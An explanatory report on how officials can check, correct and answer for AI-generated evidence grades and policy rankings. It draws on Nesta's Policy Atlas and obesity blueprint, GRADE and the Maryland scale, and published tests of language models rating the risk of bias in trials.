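# Human Review and Override of AI Evidence Grades and Policy Rankings

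## What does it mean to review or override an AI assessment of policy evidence?

Governments choosing between policies want to know which ones have worked and how far to trust the studies behind them. AI tools can now do much of the reading this requires. They search research papers and policy documents, grade the strength of the evidence for each policy intervention (a government measure such as a tax, subsidy or programme), and rank the options by how promising they look. Reviewing such an assessment means examining it before anyone acts on it, while overriding it means replacing the tool's output with a person's own decision.

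A health department team advising ministers on obesity might have a ranked list like the extract below. The extract comes from *A blueprint to halve obesity in the UK*, an online comparison by Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. People produced these figures, but Nesta's AI tool, Policy Atlas, aims to generate this kind of list for any policy area.

| Policy | Relative fall in obesity after five years | Evidence rating | Cost to government over five years |
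|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss drugs for about 3 million people a year | 41% | 5/5 | £42bn |
| Ban on price promotions of unhealthy food in shops | 29% | 4/5 | £0.5m |
| Healthiness targets for large retailers | 25% | 3/5 | £0.2m |
| Limits on where shops may place unhealthy food | 16% | 5/5 | £0.2m |
| Compulsory front-of-pack labels | 3% | 5/5 | £18m |
| Nutrition education in schools | 0% | 5/5 | £500m |

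The team has to decide whether to accept this order. The retailer targets rank above the placement rules, although the evidence for the targets is weaker. Nutrition lessons have a perfect evidence rating and no effect. Both can be correct, because the rating describes how far to trust the estimate, and there are good grounds to believe that the lessons do next to nothing for national obesity rates. Before the team can challenge any row, it has to know what went into it.

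### From a question to a ranked list

Evidence synthesis means finding, selecting, judging and combining studies to answer one question, and a systematic review is its strictest form. Reviewers start by defining the question. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) tells them to specify the population, the intervention, the alternative to it and the outcomes that matter. They then search databases, often adding reports from outside the academic journals, and screen what they find for documents relevant enough to include. From those, they extract the results in a common form, grade how trustworthy they are, and compare the options.

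Comparing policies takes work because studies of different policies rarely measure the same thing. Nesta's *Blueprint for halving obesity technical appendix* (2025) explains how its analysts converted study results into a percentage fall in obesity. If a measure cut a person's intake by 100 kilocalories a day, the analysts reduced that figure by 23%, to 77, because people make up part of the loss by eating more at other times. They put the result into a published model of how body weight responds to diet, ran it for the adults in the 2019 health surveys of England and Scotland, and counted how many had dropped below a body mass index of 30 after five years. For measures that change the food environment, they applied the effect only to people already above a healthy weight. For funded treatments, they calculated how many people the money would reach. For example, £500 million at £3,360 per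 patient pays for 148,810 people.

The final figure is relative, so the 3% for food labels means a little under one percentage point off a baseline of about 29%. Anyone who doubts that 3% might be doubting the original studies, the 23%, the weight model or the assumption about who is affected. (Nesta also assumed that people eat all the food they buy.)

Nesta's accounts of how long this took differ. *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* puts it at two years, including a six-month systematic review. *The blueprint method* describes 18 months of work and 30 rapid reviews, which are quicker and less exhaustive than systematic reviews. Nesta may have counted the two totals from different starting points. The difference in the kind of review matters more, at least for anyone who takes the blueprint as the standard an AI tool should meet.

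The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, publishes a similar product for schools, and Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* names both as inspirations for Policy Atlas. According to the foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023), its two toolkits cover more than 40 approaches to teaching and give each an average impact, an evidence rating and a cost. They measure impact in months of extra progress. One-to-one tuition and peer tutoring both come out at five months, but tuition costs considerably more. Homework in secondary schools also comes out at five months, but the evidence is very weak. The foundation tells teachers not to use the toolkits in isolation, because a school's circumstances affect what will work there.

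### How people grade evidence

An evidence hierarchy ranks study types by how well they usually support a causal claim. The main problem it deals with is selection. For example, firms that apply for a government loan scheme may be more ambitious than firms that don't, and would have grown faster even without a loan.

The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale ranks evaluations by how well they handle this. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, from the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, uses a slightly stricter version than the original. A level 1 study only compares people who got the policy with people who did not, or the same people before and after. Level 2 adds statistical controls. A level 3 study compares the change in the treated group with the change in a similar untreated group. Level 4 requires that something assigned the policy almost at random, such as an eligibility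 cut-off that separates near-identical applicants. Level 5 requires deliberate randomisation. The centre also uses the scale to help screen studies for its reviews, shortlisting only those that could reach level 3.

What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016) scores a study's method separately from how well the researchers carried it out. An Irish trial of a programme for families from pregnancy to school age gets 5 for method and 3 for implementation. Its comparison community was added later, without randomisation; the evaluators did not discuss how many mothers dropped out; and neighbours could have shared the programme's materials with one another. The guide acknowledges that ranking studies "is not an exact science" and that experts can disagree about a score.

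GRADE, the most widely used method in health care, rates a whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately for each outcome. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* explains the starting points: randomised trials begin at high and observational studies generally at low. Five things can then lower the rating:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in the design or conduct of the studies
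- inconsistency, where results differ and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, where the studies covered different people, measures or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, where the data leave too wide a range of possible effects
- publication bias, where disappointing results never appeared in print

The rating can go up if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

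*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) includes a worked example on compression stockings for long flights. The certainty is high that stockings prevent clots without symptoms. It is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the data do not rule out a small increase. It is low for swelling, because the studies used an unvalidated measure and did not blind the measurement to who wore stockings. A single review can therefore yield three grades, so "the evidence on stockings is strong" would be a poor summary.

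GRADE's reasons for doubting evidence apply well enough to policy, but its starting points fit less well. A national tax or an advertising ban is hard to randomise, so the evidence for it will usually start at low. Nesta looked at GRADE and five other scales and adopted none of them, mainly because most gave too little weight to whether a result would hold outside the study. It built its own five-point scale, on which real-world implementation counts about as much as trials. A simulation with well-validated assumptions scores 3 on Nesta's scale, whereas the local growth centre's guide treats impact modelling as impossible to score. The same evidence could therefore get a middling grade from one team and no grade from another without either team making an error.

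The Education Endowment Foundation first awards an approach "padlocks" based on its number of qualifying studies, from one padlock for at least 11 studies to the full five for at least 120. It then removes padlocks if, for example, few of the studies are recent, few are randomised, or the results vary without explanation.

All of these methods still involve judgement. Cochrane, the international network for medical reviews, advises that two people should ideally grade the evidence independently and then agree on any downgrade. Nesta used a panel of 17 academics, who scored each policy independently during a workshop and then discussed the results as a group. Nesta then adjusted the scores. One of its stated reasons was to use the whole scale, including the top end, so that the ratings would be less harsh. This is reasonable in a display meant for comparing policies, but it means that a 5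 in the blueprint partly reflects how the other policies scored.

### Where an expert can step in

An expert can change the outcome by changing which evidence is included, how it is graded, or how the options are ranked. A change at an earlier stage can alter more of the later work.

Front-of-pack food labels show how a change in the evidence can alter a policy's ranking. When Nesta updated its blueprint, it used new research from real-world settings instead of laboratory studies. *Six things we learned from updating our blueprint to halve obesity* reports that the modelled impact of the labels fell from 7% to 3%. The new model also counted products that currently carry no voluntary label, so the studies were not the only change. The fall moves labels from "high" to "moderate" impact on Nesta's bands. They rank ninth on the current list, and at 7% they would rank seventh, above calorie limits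 for manufacturers and diet replacement programmes. New evidence can also change the grade, because consistent laboratory studies alone earn 3 out of 5 on Nesta's scale, while a 5 requires controlled and real-world studies to agree.

Correcting an evidence grade may not change the policy ranking. The blueprint ranks policies by modelled impact, so retailer targets would stay in third place if an expert cut their evidence rating from 3 to 2. If the department refused to consider anything rated below 3, the same correction would remove them from the list. Whoever corrects a grade needs to know whether any later step depends on it.

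Re-ranking means changing the order the tool produced without changing the studies or grades behind it. Sometimes that is right. GRADE separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, and the *GRADE Handbook* gives the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for an advanced lung cancer. The evidence is high quality, but a panel may recommend the treatment only weakly because patients gain just a few months of life and have serious side effects. A policy team may also rank a cheap measure above a more effective one that it cannot afford. But if an expert moves a policy down because the tool missed an important study, the next person to use the tool's estimate will still get the wrong one.

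In the blueprint, one complaint about the ranking led to a change in the policies being ranked. Two experts asked why a ban on unhealthy food advertising on public transport should cut obesity by about 4.5% when a ban on the same advertising on television and online should have no effect. After discussion with its advisers, Nesta merged the two bans into one policy.

### Checking, correcting and answering for the result

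A reviewer checks an output by comparing it with something else, such as the original study or what they already know, and may leave it unchanged. To correct it, the reviewer needs a better answer and the authority to substitute it. Being answerable for the result means having to justify it afterwards, whoever or whatever produced it. An official rule that a human must "oversee" an AI tool has little meaning unless it specifies whether the human has to check the output, correct it or answer for it.

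Nesta invited 107 experts to review the ranking in a 10-to-15-minute survey, and 42 completed it. The 17 advisers discussed the disputed cases, and Nesta agreed the final order. No adviser saw every decision, though each could query any of them. Three survey respondents thought the blueprint underrated limits on restaurants and takeaways. The advisers concluded that many of those businesses were too small for the proposed laws to reach, and the lower ranking stood. Their discussion was still a check on the ranking, even though it led to no change. Nesta is accountable for the list, and ministers for any policy they base on it.

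On average, the 42 experts' rankings did not differ significantly from the one Nesta's model had produced. The model may have had the order about right, but the experts saw its order first and needed to move only the policies they thought were misplaced. Because no group ranked the policies from scratch, the survey cannot show how much of the agreement came from this starting point.

Reviewers who start from an AI tool's assessment risk automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss what the automation failed to flag. Following wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, a tool gives 5 out of 5 to a handful of laboratory studies, and the reviewer accepts the grade but could have seen the problem. Missing what the tool failed to flag is an error of omission. For example, the tool's search doesn't find an important evaluation, and the reviewer,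 who gets no warning, doesn't look for it.

Omissions are harder to catch from a finished list. Nesta began with more than 150 proposals and cut them to about 30, reducing more than ten tax and pricing ideas to two. It made these cuts deliberately and published its reasons. If a tool had dropped the same proposals by mistake, the list would look just as complete, and only someone who already knew of the missing proposals would think to ask about them.

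## How does an AI tool turn documents into a ranked list of policies?

Policy Atlas follows much the same stages as the analysts behind the obesity blueprint, but it takes minutes and bases some of its most important judgements on a title and an abstract. A user types in a policy question, such as how to finance heat pumps so that more homes install them. The tool finds documents, drops the irrelevant ones, labels the rest by type of evidence, extracts their findings, groups the findings by policy and scores each group. Most of these steps use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, but the scoring uses fixed rules.

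### Finding and sorting the documents

The tool starts by suggesting narrower versions of the question, which the user can accept, add to or ignore. The user can also restrict the search by date and country, and choose which research methods or types of outcome to include or leave out. The tool then searches two databases, OpenAlex and Overton, rather than the open web. Nesta says OpenAlex has more than 400 million academic works and Overton has more than 20 million policy documents.

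Two models then assess each document the search finds, using its title and abstract. According to Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini assesses whether the document is relevant, while the newer GPT-5.2 assigns it to a category of evidence, such as systematic review or expert opinion. Nesta separates the two assessments because a think-tank report can address the user's exact question and still be weak evidence that a policy works. The tool keeps the weaker documents and shows their evidence categories, since an official who wants to know how people experienced a scheme may need interviews more than trials.

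The tool then extracts the interventions each document discusses, along with the outcomes, effect sizes and main conclusions. Nesta says it uses the full text where it can get it. Nesta designed its first extraction process for single studies, which have one sample and their own results. That process ran into trouble with systematic reviews, which report the combined findings of many studies, so Nesta built a second one for them. A document that was given the wrong label in the previous step presumably goes through the wrong process.

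Finally, the tool groups similar interventions into "themes". A theme on heat pump loans might contain a trial, two surveys and a ministry report. The user compares themes, each of which is in effect a policy option.

### Why Nesta gave up a single score

The first version of Policy Atlas asked a language model to score evidence directly against a written rubric, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The scale ran from 1 for anecdotes to 5 for a robust randomised trial with a large sample, and the model briefly explained each rating.

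Nesta found that the ratings were inconsistent and that the model did not handle different types of document well. A government strategy paper, for example, is hard to place on a scale that runs from anecdotes to large trials. Users also had trouble interpreting the score because they could not always tell how the tool had reached it.

Suppose the model gives a document three stars and an official thinks it deserves two. The three stars might reflect the study's design, its sample size or a confident tone in the abstract, and the official can't tell which to dispute. If the tool instead labels the document "quasi-experimental", meaning that it compares similar groups without deliberate randomisation, the official can check the label against the methods section. An official who accepts the label but thinks quasi-experimental studies get too many stars disagrees with Nesta's hierarchy, which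 is public and applies equally to every document.

The new hierarchy runs from one star for expert opinion to five for systematic reviews. Nesta based it on medical evidence hierarchies and the Maryland scale, then widened it to include policy documents and qualitative research. The hierarchy gives meta-analyses, which pool results statistically, the same score as other systematic reviews, and quasi-experimental studies the same score as randomised trials. Nesta accepted some loss of precision to keep the scale easy to read. The tool then applies a few simple rules, such as a penalty for causal studies with small samples.

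This makes the scores easier to challenge, but it also means they mostly describe a study's type. The local growth centre gave the Irish trial a 5 for its method and a 3 for implementation. A tool that classifies from abstracts would mostly pick up the 5 and miss the 3. A trial that lost half its participants could get the same score as one that kept them all, if the sample was large enough. Nesta calls the categories an approximation, and it does not report whether the new scores match experts' grades more closely than the old ones did.

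Nesta is also unsure whether one hierarchy should serve every policy area. The rules are currently the same for adult social care and education. But a small observational study in adult social care may not deserve a penalty if it aims to capture people's experience of a service. In education, where researchers often struggle to recruit enough schools or pupils to detect an effect, a small sample may deserve a larger penalty than it gets now.

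### How often the labels are right

Nesta tested the labelling on 90 samples that people had already labelled, covering its three main areas of work. It tried GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with two versions of the instructions. GPT-5.2 did best, labelling 69 of the 90 samples correctly (76.7%).

With only 90 samples, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 84%. Nesta also appears to have chosen the best-scoring combination on the same samples it used to report the accuracy, so 76.7% is probably slightly too high.

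Which 21 the model got wrong matters more than the total. If it labels a randomised trial as quasi-experimental, the score stays the same because both categories earn equal stars, but if it labels an opinion piece as a systematic review, the score rises from one star to five. Nesta published only the overall accuracy, so the errors could be mostly harmless or mostly serious. Nesta also does not say how many people labelled each sample, so some of the errors could be cases on which two people would disagree.

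The tool has one safeguard against bad labels. GPT-5.2 gives each label a confidence score, and the tool uses only labels that score above a threshold. This will remove errors if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Nesta has not said where it set the threshold or how well the model's confidence scores match its accuracy.

The test covers one step of the process. It cannot show whether the search found the right documents, whether GPT-4.1-mini threw out any it should have kept, or whether the extracted effect sizes match the originals.

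### How one label can change a policy's score

To score a theme, Policy Atlas sets aside labels below the confidence threshold, takes the highest score among the remaining documents, and then applies caps. A cap is the highest score a theme can receive, however good its best document is. Nesta applies caps for reasons that include small samples, evidence from a single study, and too little evidence overall.

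A good reason to take the highest score rather than the average is that a policy should not lose marks just because many people have written about it. A policy with one strong systematic review and nine opinion pieces would average 1.4 stars, even though the opinion pieces do not weaken the review.

The rule's weakness is that one wrong label can decide the result. The table shows five invented documents about interest-free loans for heat pumps. Nesta gives expert opinion one star and a systematic review five, but the scores in between and the caps are invented. Suppose that a theme with only one causal study can score at most 3, and a theme with fewer than three documents at most 2.

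| Invented document | Tool's label | Score | Correct label | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's overview of loan schemes in six countries | Systematic review | 5 | Narrative review | 2 |
| Comparison of 1,800 households just above and below an income limit for loans | Quasi-experimental | 4 | Quasi-experimental | 4 |
| Survey of 900 borrowers | Observational | 3 | Observational | 3 |
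| Ministry report on a pilot scheme | Policy report | 2 | Policy report | 2 |
| Article by a heating industry adviser | Expert opinion | 1 | Expert opinion | 1 |

The professor discussed the studies she knew about and did not search for others, so her overview is a narrative review. She writes in her abstract only that the article reviews the international evidence, and the model labels the article a systematic review with high confidence.

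With that label, the highest score is 5. Neither cap applies, because there are five documents and a systematic review combines many studies, so the theme gets 5.

When a reviewer corrects the label, the overview's score drops to 2, and the highest score becomes the 4 from the income-limit study. That study is now the only causal evidence in the theme, so the first cap applies and lowers the theme's score to 3. The wrong label had both supplied the top score and kept the cap from applying. If the tool had averaged the five scores instead, the correction would have lowered the theme's score only from 3.0 to 2.4.

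If grants for heat pumps score 4, a list sorted by strength of evidence would put loans above grants before the correction and below them afterwards, even though nothing about grants has changed.

Most corrections would not change the theme's score. If the survey turned out to be a set of interviews worth two stars, the theme would still score 3. A reviewer with ten minutes should therefore check the highest-scoring document first and, if its score drops, check whichever document is now highest. The reviewer should also look for strong documents that the tool has scored too low, because a systematic review adds nothing to the score if the tool's confidence in its label is below the threshold.

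Large themes need more care because they are more likely to contain a wrongly labeled document. If the model labeled a hypothetical 2% of weaker documents as systematic reviews, and these errors were independent, a theme with five weaker documents would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such error. With fifty weaker documents, the chance would be about 64%. A wider search could therefore raise a policy's score without finding any better evidence.

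None of the caps Nesta names applies when studies disagree. If one systematic review finds that loans work and another finds that they don't, the theme could still get 5. Under GRADE, raters would lower the rating if nobody could explain the difference. An expert who knows both reviews could point out the disagreement, but anyone else would see no sign of it in the score.

### From evidence scores to a ranking

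A useful ranking needs an estimate of impact as well as an evidence score, because a policy can have a high evidence score without working, as the blueprint's nutrition lessons show. Nesta promised a table with both when it described its plans for Policy Atlas, and it hoped to add cost-effectiveness later.

In the first version, a language model rated predicted impact from 1 to 5. Nesta says 1 stood for speculative claims and 5 for strong causal evidence, which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. Read literally, this scale would have given nutrition lessons a high impact score too, since there is good evidence that they achieve nothing. Nesta may have given the model fuller instructions than this summary suggests. In its later account, Nesta explains how it replaced the evidence rating but does not mention the impact rating.

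Policy Atlas extracts effect sizes from the documents. The blueprint's analysts converted theirs to a common unit, but Nesta does not describe any such step in Policy Atlas. One study of a heat pump loan scheme might count installations while a study of another scheme measures carbon saved, and a reader could not tell from those figures which scheme did better.

As of September 2026, Nesta's evidence search was live in beta and options appraisal was next. The roadmap includes comparing policies with one another and with doing nothing, based on their impact, strength of evidence and whether they would transfer to a new setting. Until this comparison is available, the evidence score is the best-documented part of any ranking the tool produces. Officials should check whether a policy is ranked first because of its evidence or its expected effect.

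### What users and experts can change

Users have the most control before the search runs, when they can reword the question and set the inclusion criteria. After that, the interface shows each document's evidence category and the model's explanation for choosing it, which is enough for a careful reader to notice the professor's mislabelled overview. But Nesta does not describe any way to correct the label and have the tool recalculate the theme's score. The reader can discount the score in their own advice, but a colleague who opens the same theme will still see a 5.

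When Nesta presented the first version, it said experts would always need to validate the results. It wanted to add expert rankings of interventions and a way for experts to suggest types of evidence to include or exclude. *AI-powered tool for rapid evidence synthesis in policymaking*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, dates that version to November 2025 and invites experts to help check the tool's output.

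Neither feature appears in Nesta's September 2026 description of the tool or on the roadmap published with it. The closest item on the roadmap is stakeholder mapping, which would identify experts for a policy team to consult but would not use their answers to update the grades or the ranking. The code is open source, so a department with its own developers could build the missing features.

### What the pilots measured

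By September 2026, roughly 100 people in UK government departments had tried Policy Atlas, and it had supported more than 1,000 searches. The users included 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office, according to *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026). Nesta gathered their views through usage data, message channels and short interviews with people who had used the tool for real tasks.

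The users it quotes were positive. A principal research officer at the health department said that the tool had saved a great deal of time on an urgent request about what other countries do, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. That is only one person's experience, but a department should hope for the same result, because an official who spent less time weighing the evidence would rely more on the tool's labels. Nearly one in four of those labels was wrong in Nesta's test. Policy Atlas and Kanders themselves say that the tool does not replace an analyst, a systematic review or a full appraisal.

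All of this shows that officials find the tool useful, but not that it finds the right policies. A fairer test would run Policy Atlas on a question that experts have already answered with a full review, then compare the results. Nesta said it was doing this with some of its own earlier systematic reviews, including one on parenting programmes, and would share the results with users. It does not appear to have published them, so there is no public figure for how many of the experts' studies the tool finds or how often it puts the same policies at the top.

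### A tool that drafts for a reviewer

Mathematica, an American research organisation, has built a tool that gives people a more definite role. Mathematica works with the federal agencies that run evidence clearinghouses, which are public collections of studies rated for quality. Its *Modernizing evidence reviews to drive faster, smarter decisions* (2025) describes how the tool writes a "seed review", a first draft of a study's assessment. The draft contains the study's findings, a preliminary quality rating and the reasons for that rating. It also flags missing information that the reviewer may need to request from the study's authors. A trained reviewer then works from the draft to produce the final assessment.

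In Mathematica's own tests, the tool rated about two-thirds of studies correctly and made an average of one potentially consequential error per review. It was better at explaining its reasoning than at choosing the final rating. The article does not say how many studies the tests covered.

The two-thirds figure for Mathematica's tool and Policy Atlas's 76.7% measure performance on different tasks. Policy Atlas has to identify a document's type, and a tool could correctly label every trial as a trial without identifying which ones are trustworthy. Mathematica's tool has to judge a study against detailed quality criteria, which is closer to what the local growth centre did when it marked down the Irish trial.

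The bigger difference is that Mathematica's tool gives each draft, with any mistakes in it, to a trained reviewer whose job is to assess that study, while in Policy Atlas a wrong label directly affects the theme's score. The first person to see that label may be an official with a meeting in two hours. Mathematica's arrangement still depends on the reviewer noticing the error, and if a draft's explanation is better than its rating, the explanation could make a wrong rating look well supported. Mathematica reports how accurate the drafts were, but not how many of their errors remained in the finished reviews.

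## How accurate are AI grades of evidence quality?

In tests on medical trials, AI tools that grade evidence directly from the documents usually match the human grade between 40% and 65% of the time. Tools that apply fixed rules to judgements people have already made match it far more often, with agreement above 95% in one large test. Neither figure means much unless we also know how often two graders would agree by chance and how reliable the human grade is. There are fewer tests on policy evidence, and the most similar medical test, which used non-randomised studies, gave some of the worst results.

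### Agreement beyond chance

URSE is an experimental tool that partly automates an adaptation of GRADE. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports that URSE's ratings matched human ratings 63.2% of the time in a test on 115 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials.

Some of those matches would have happened anyway. If human graders rate most reviews low or moderate, and the tool does too, the two will often coincide even if the tool ignores the evidence. Cohen's kappa takes this into account. It divides the agreement a tool achieved beyond chance by the most it could have achieved beyond chance:

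kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. URSE scored 0.44. With an observed agreement of 63.2%, that implies that chance alone would have produced a match on about 34% of the reviews. URSE therefore achieved about 29 of the 66 percentage points possible above chance. Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", one between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair", and one between 0 and 0.20 "slight". In its basic form, kappa counts every mismatch equally, so rating a review moderate instead of high counts the same as rating it very low instead of high.

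URSE was right 97% of the time about whether there were enough participants, 98% about the quality of the review's methods and 90% about how much the results varied, but only 73% about risk of bias. If the errors were independent and any one of them made the final grade wrong, URSE would get 62% of grades right, which is almost exactly its actual accuracy. That may be a coincidence, since errors can cluster and some won't change the final grade. Under the same assumptions, raising the risk-of-bias figure to 97% would raise overall accuracy to 83%, far more than any other single improvement would.

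### Rating the risk of bias

Risk of bias is also where researchers have tested language models most. Assessors using RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for trials, answer factual questions in five areas, such as how the trial assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. Rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five.

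Researchers usually test accuracy by having a model rate trials that human reviewers have already rated, then comparing the ratings. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, 2025) gave the model full papers and any available protocol or registry entry. They described the RoB 2 method without naming it, in case the model had memorised the published ratings. Huang, Lai and colleagues (*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, 2025) used some trials to examine the effect of being assigned to a treatment and others to examine the effect of sticking to it. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, 2025) used the older version of the Cochrane tool and supplied only the methods section of each paper. Nagao and Kawakita (*Assessing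 the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*, 2026) ran three models on the same trials from obstetrics and gynaecology reviews.

| Test | Model | Trials | Overall agreement with published ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 (February 2024) | 100 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Huang and colleagues, assignment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 20 | 57.5% | – |
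| Huang and colleagues, adherence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 20 | 70% | – |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o (February 2025) | 75 | 50.7% | 0.22 |
| Nagao and Kawakita | ChatGPT-5 (released August 2025) | 180 | 60–62% | 0.36–0.40 |

The 70% may be the least impressive result in the table, although it looks like the best. Cochrane's reviewers had rated at least 18 of those 20 trials high risk, so a tool that answered "high" every time would have scored 90% or more. Answering "high" every time would also have beaten ChatGPT-4o, because human reviewers rated 53 of its 75 trials (71%) high risk. A department should therefore ask any supplier who quotes an accuracy figure how often the most common answer was correct.

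Models also differ in the direction of their errors. ChatGPT-4o rated 24 trials low risk of bias, but human reviewers had rated 12 of them high risk. Using it to select trustworthy trials would have let those 12 through. It never rated a trial high risk that the reviewers had rated low risk. (The reviewers could draw on protocols and supplementary files that the model didn't have.) *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-o3 was harsher than human reviewers, rating 34% of 50 trials high risk, compared with 12% in the original reviews. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model's grades are generous or harsh without testing that model.

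Newer models seem better at this. On Nagao and Kawakita's 180 trials, ChatGPT-4o scored 45% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43%, well below ChatGPT-5, and models released since may have improved again. But all three had trouble with selective reporting, where researchers publish only the outcomes that came out well. Agreement there was only 47% to 51%, probably because the models could not look up what the researchers had originally registered. A better model would not fix that without access to the registries.

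*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) includes a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tests whether a model's ratings follow from its own answers under the RoB 2 rules, not whether those answers are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect at recognising which questions applied (98.9%). In four of the five areas, its rating matched what the rules would give from its answers between 88% and 99% of the time. In the fifth, which asks whether people received the treatment as planned, the figure was 58%. Only 45% of its complete assessments were consistent from start to finish. Multiplying the five area figures gives 47%, so most of the drop seems to come from errors building up across areas, as in URSE, with the fifth area accounting for most of it.

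The same researchers compared the passages models cited with the ones human reviewers quoted. In 35.5% of all cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right rating without citing closely matching text. They call these blind guesses, but that may be too harsh. Their test required a lot of overlap, and the model could have cited a different sentence that supported the rating equally well. Even when the model found the right passage, its rating was wrong 18.6% of the time. A reviewer who only checks that a quotation is genuine would miss those errors.

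All of these tests used randomised trials, and Rose and colleagues excluded reviews on public health and welfare. Most policy evaluations are not randomised. The nearest comparison for those is Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026), who had versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT apply ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies, to 171 medical studies. Gemini had the highest overall agreement with human reviewers, at 40%, compared with 23% for GPT. On selection, the main problem that evidence hierarchies for policy are meant to address, GPT agreed with the reviewers 14% of the time. The conditions favoured the models, because the researchers used only studies on which two human teams had agreed and counted only those where a model had given the same answer twice.

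Running a tool twice will catch unstable grades, but not errors it makes both times. Claude gave the same answer on both runs between 80% and 98% of the time, depending on the area, yet agreed poorly with the reviewers.

### Letting fixed rules combine the judgements

One remedy for the build-up of errors is to have a model answer the factual questions and apply the rules for the rest. When Huang, Lai and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, agreement on the adherence trials rose from 70% to 90%. That group was so lopsided that the increase is hard to interpret, and agreement on the assignment trials rose by only about five percentage points. Still, the change takes almost no extra work and gives a reviewer specific answers to check instead of a verdict. Policy Atlas divides the work in a similar way, but its rules use labels that were right 76.7% of the time in Nesta's test.

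Rules do much better when people prepare what goes into them. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) used rules to grade 374 comparisons between two treatments. The comparisons came from two network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once by combining studies of different pairs. For the 292 comparisons based on a single study, the rules' grades always matched the reviewers'. For the other 82, the overall grades matched 96% of the time, so the reviewers overturned about three.

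Most of the difficult judgements came before the rules were applied. The rules used risk-of-bias ratings for each study, ratings of how directly each study addressed the question, and statistics on how much the results varied. Two people had made the directness ratings independently and then settled their differences. The rules then determined how far to lower the certainty for risk of bias, indirectness and inconsistency. They did not cover GRADE's other two reasons for lowering certainty, imprecision and publication bias.

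A single study has no other results to be inconsistent with, and its grade follows almost automatically from the two ratings. The reviewers also saw the suggested grade before confirming or changing it, which could explain some of the agreement. Nesta's 42 experts likewise saw the model's ranking first. The result is good evidence that rules can reproduce how reviewers apply GRADE, but an incorrect risk-of-bias rating would have carried over into the grade.

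The GRADE Working Group, the international body responsible for the method, is building an official tool on similar lines. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, describe GRADErater and the seven principles behind it:

- It follows current GRADE guidance.
- It is transparent.
- People oversee it.
- It works by decision rules.
- It is easy to use.
- Users can understand it.
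- Its developers keep improving it.

The group drew the rules from official GRADE sources, and GRADE experts validated them. It is now evaluating the first version and has not yet sought formal approval. It plans to add generative AI features after the launch. The tool's stated purpose is to help people apply GRADE, so people still assign the grade.

*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists decisions that the reviewer has to specify or check, including the original question, the source for people's risk without treatment, the point at which flawed studies dominate the evidence, and the smallest effect that would matter for each outcome. Guyatt helped develop GRADE, and his group is working on its own AI instrument. He wants the AI to justify its key decisions so that somebody with a deep understanding of GRADE can check them.

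A tool cannot always grade evidence from the documents alone, because the grade can depend on the smallest effect that matters to the reviewer. Suppose that studies of food labels put the fall in obesity somewhere between 1% and 5%. A reviewer who asks whether labels have any effect can be fairly certain that they do. If the reviewer's department would only consider a fall of at least 3% worthwhile, the reviewer has to be less certain, because much of the range lies below that. Both grades are correct, but a tool that isn't told which question to answer will still give a grade for one of them.

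### What the tests say about policy evidence

Most grading tools are designed for medicine. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of studies published up to February 2025, found twelve tools. More than half were for randomised trials, and half were still experimental.

In some of the largest work on policy documents, the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) used its AI Reader to extract 81,758 short summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits covering 116 countries (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026, *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*). The extractions agreed with human coding about 85% of the time. This is encouraging for extracting findings from long government reports, but grading the evidence for those findings is a different task.

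The next step in SEI's process, in which smaller models sort the summaries into categories, comes closer to grading evidence quality. One model classifies attribution, meaning how strongly an evaluation ties the outcome to the policy. It classified 80.4% of 102 test summaries correctly. (The brief's text gives average accuracy across all nine models as 90%, but the figures in its table average about 85%.) Extra training on the language of evaluations improved six of the nine models but made the attribution model worse. Dzebo and Kappe think this is because attribution depends on context, such as knowing what a strong causal claim looks like.

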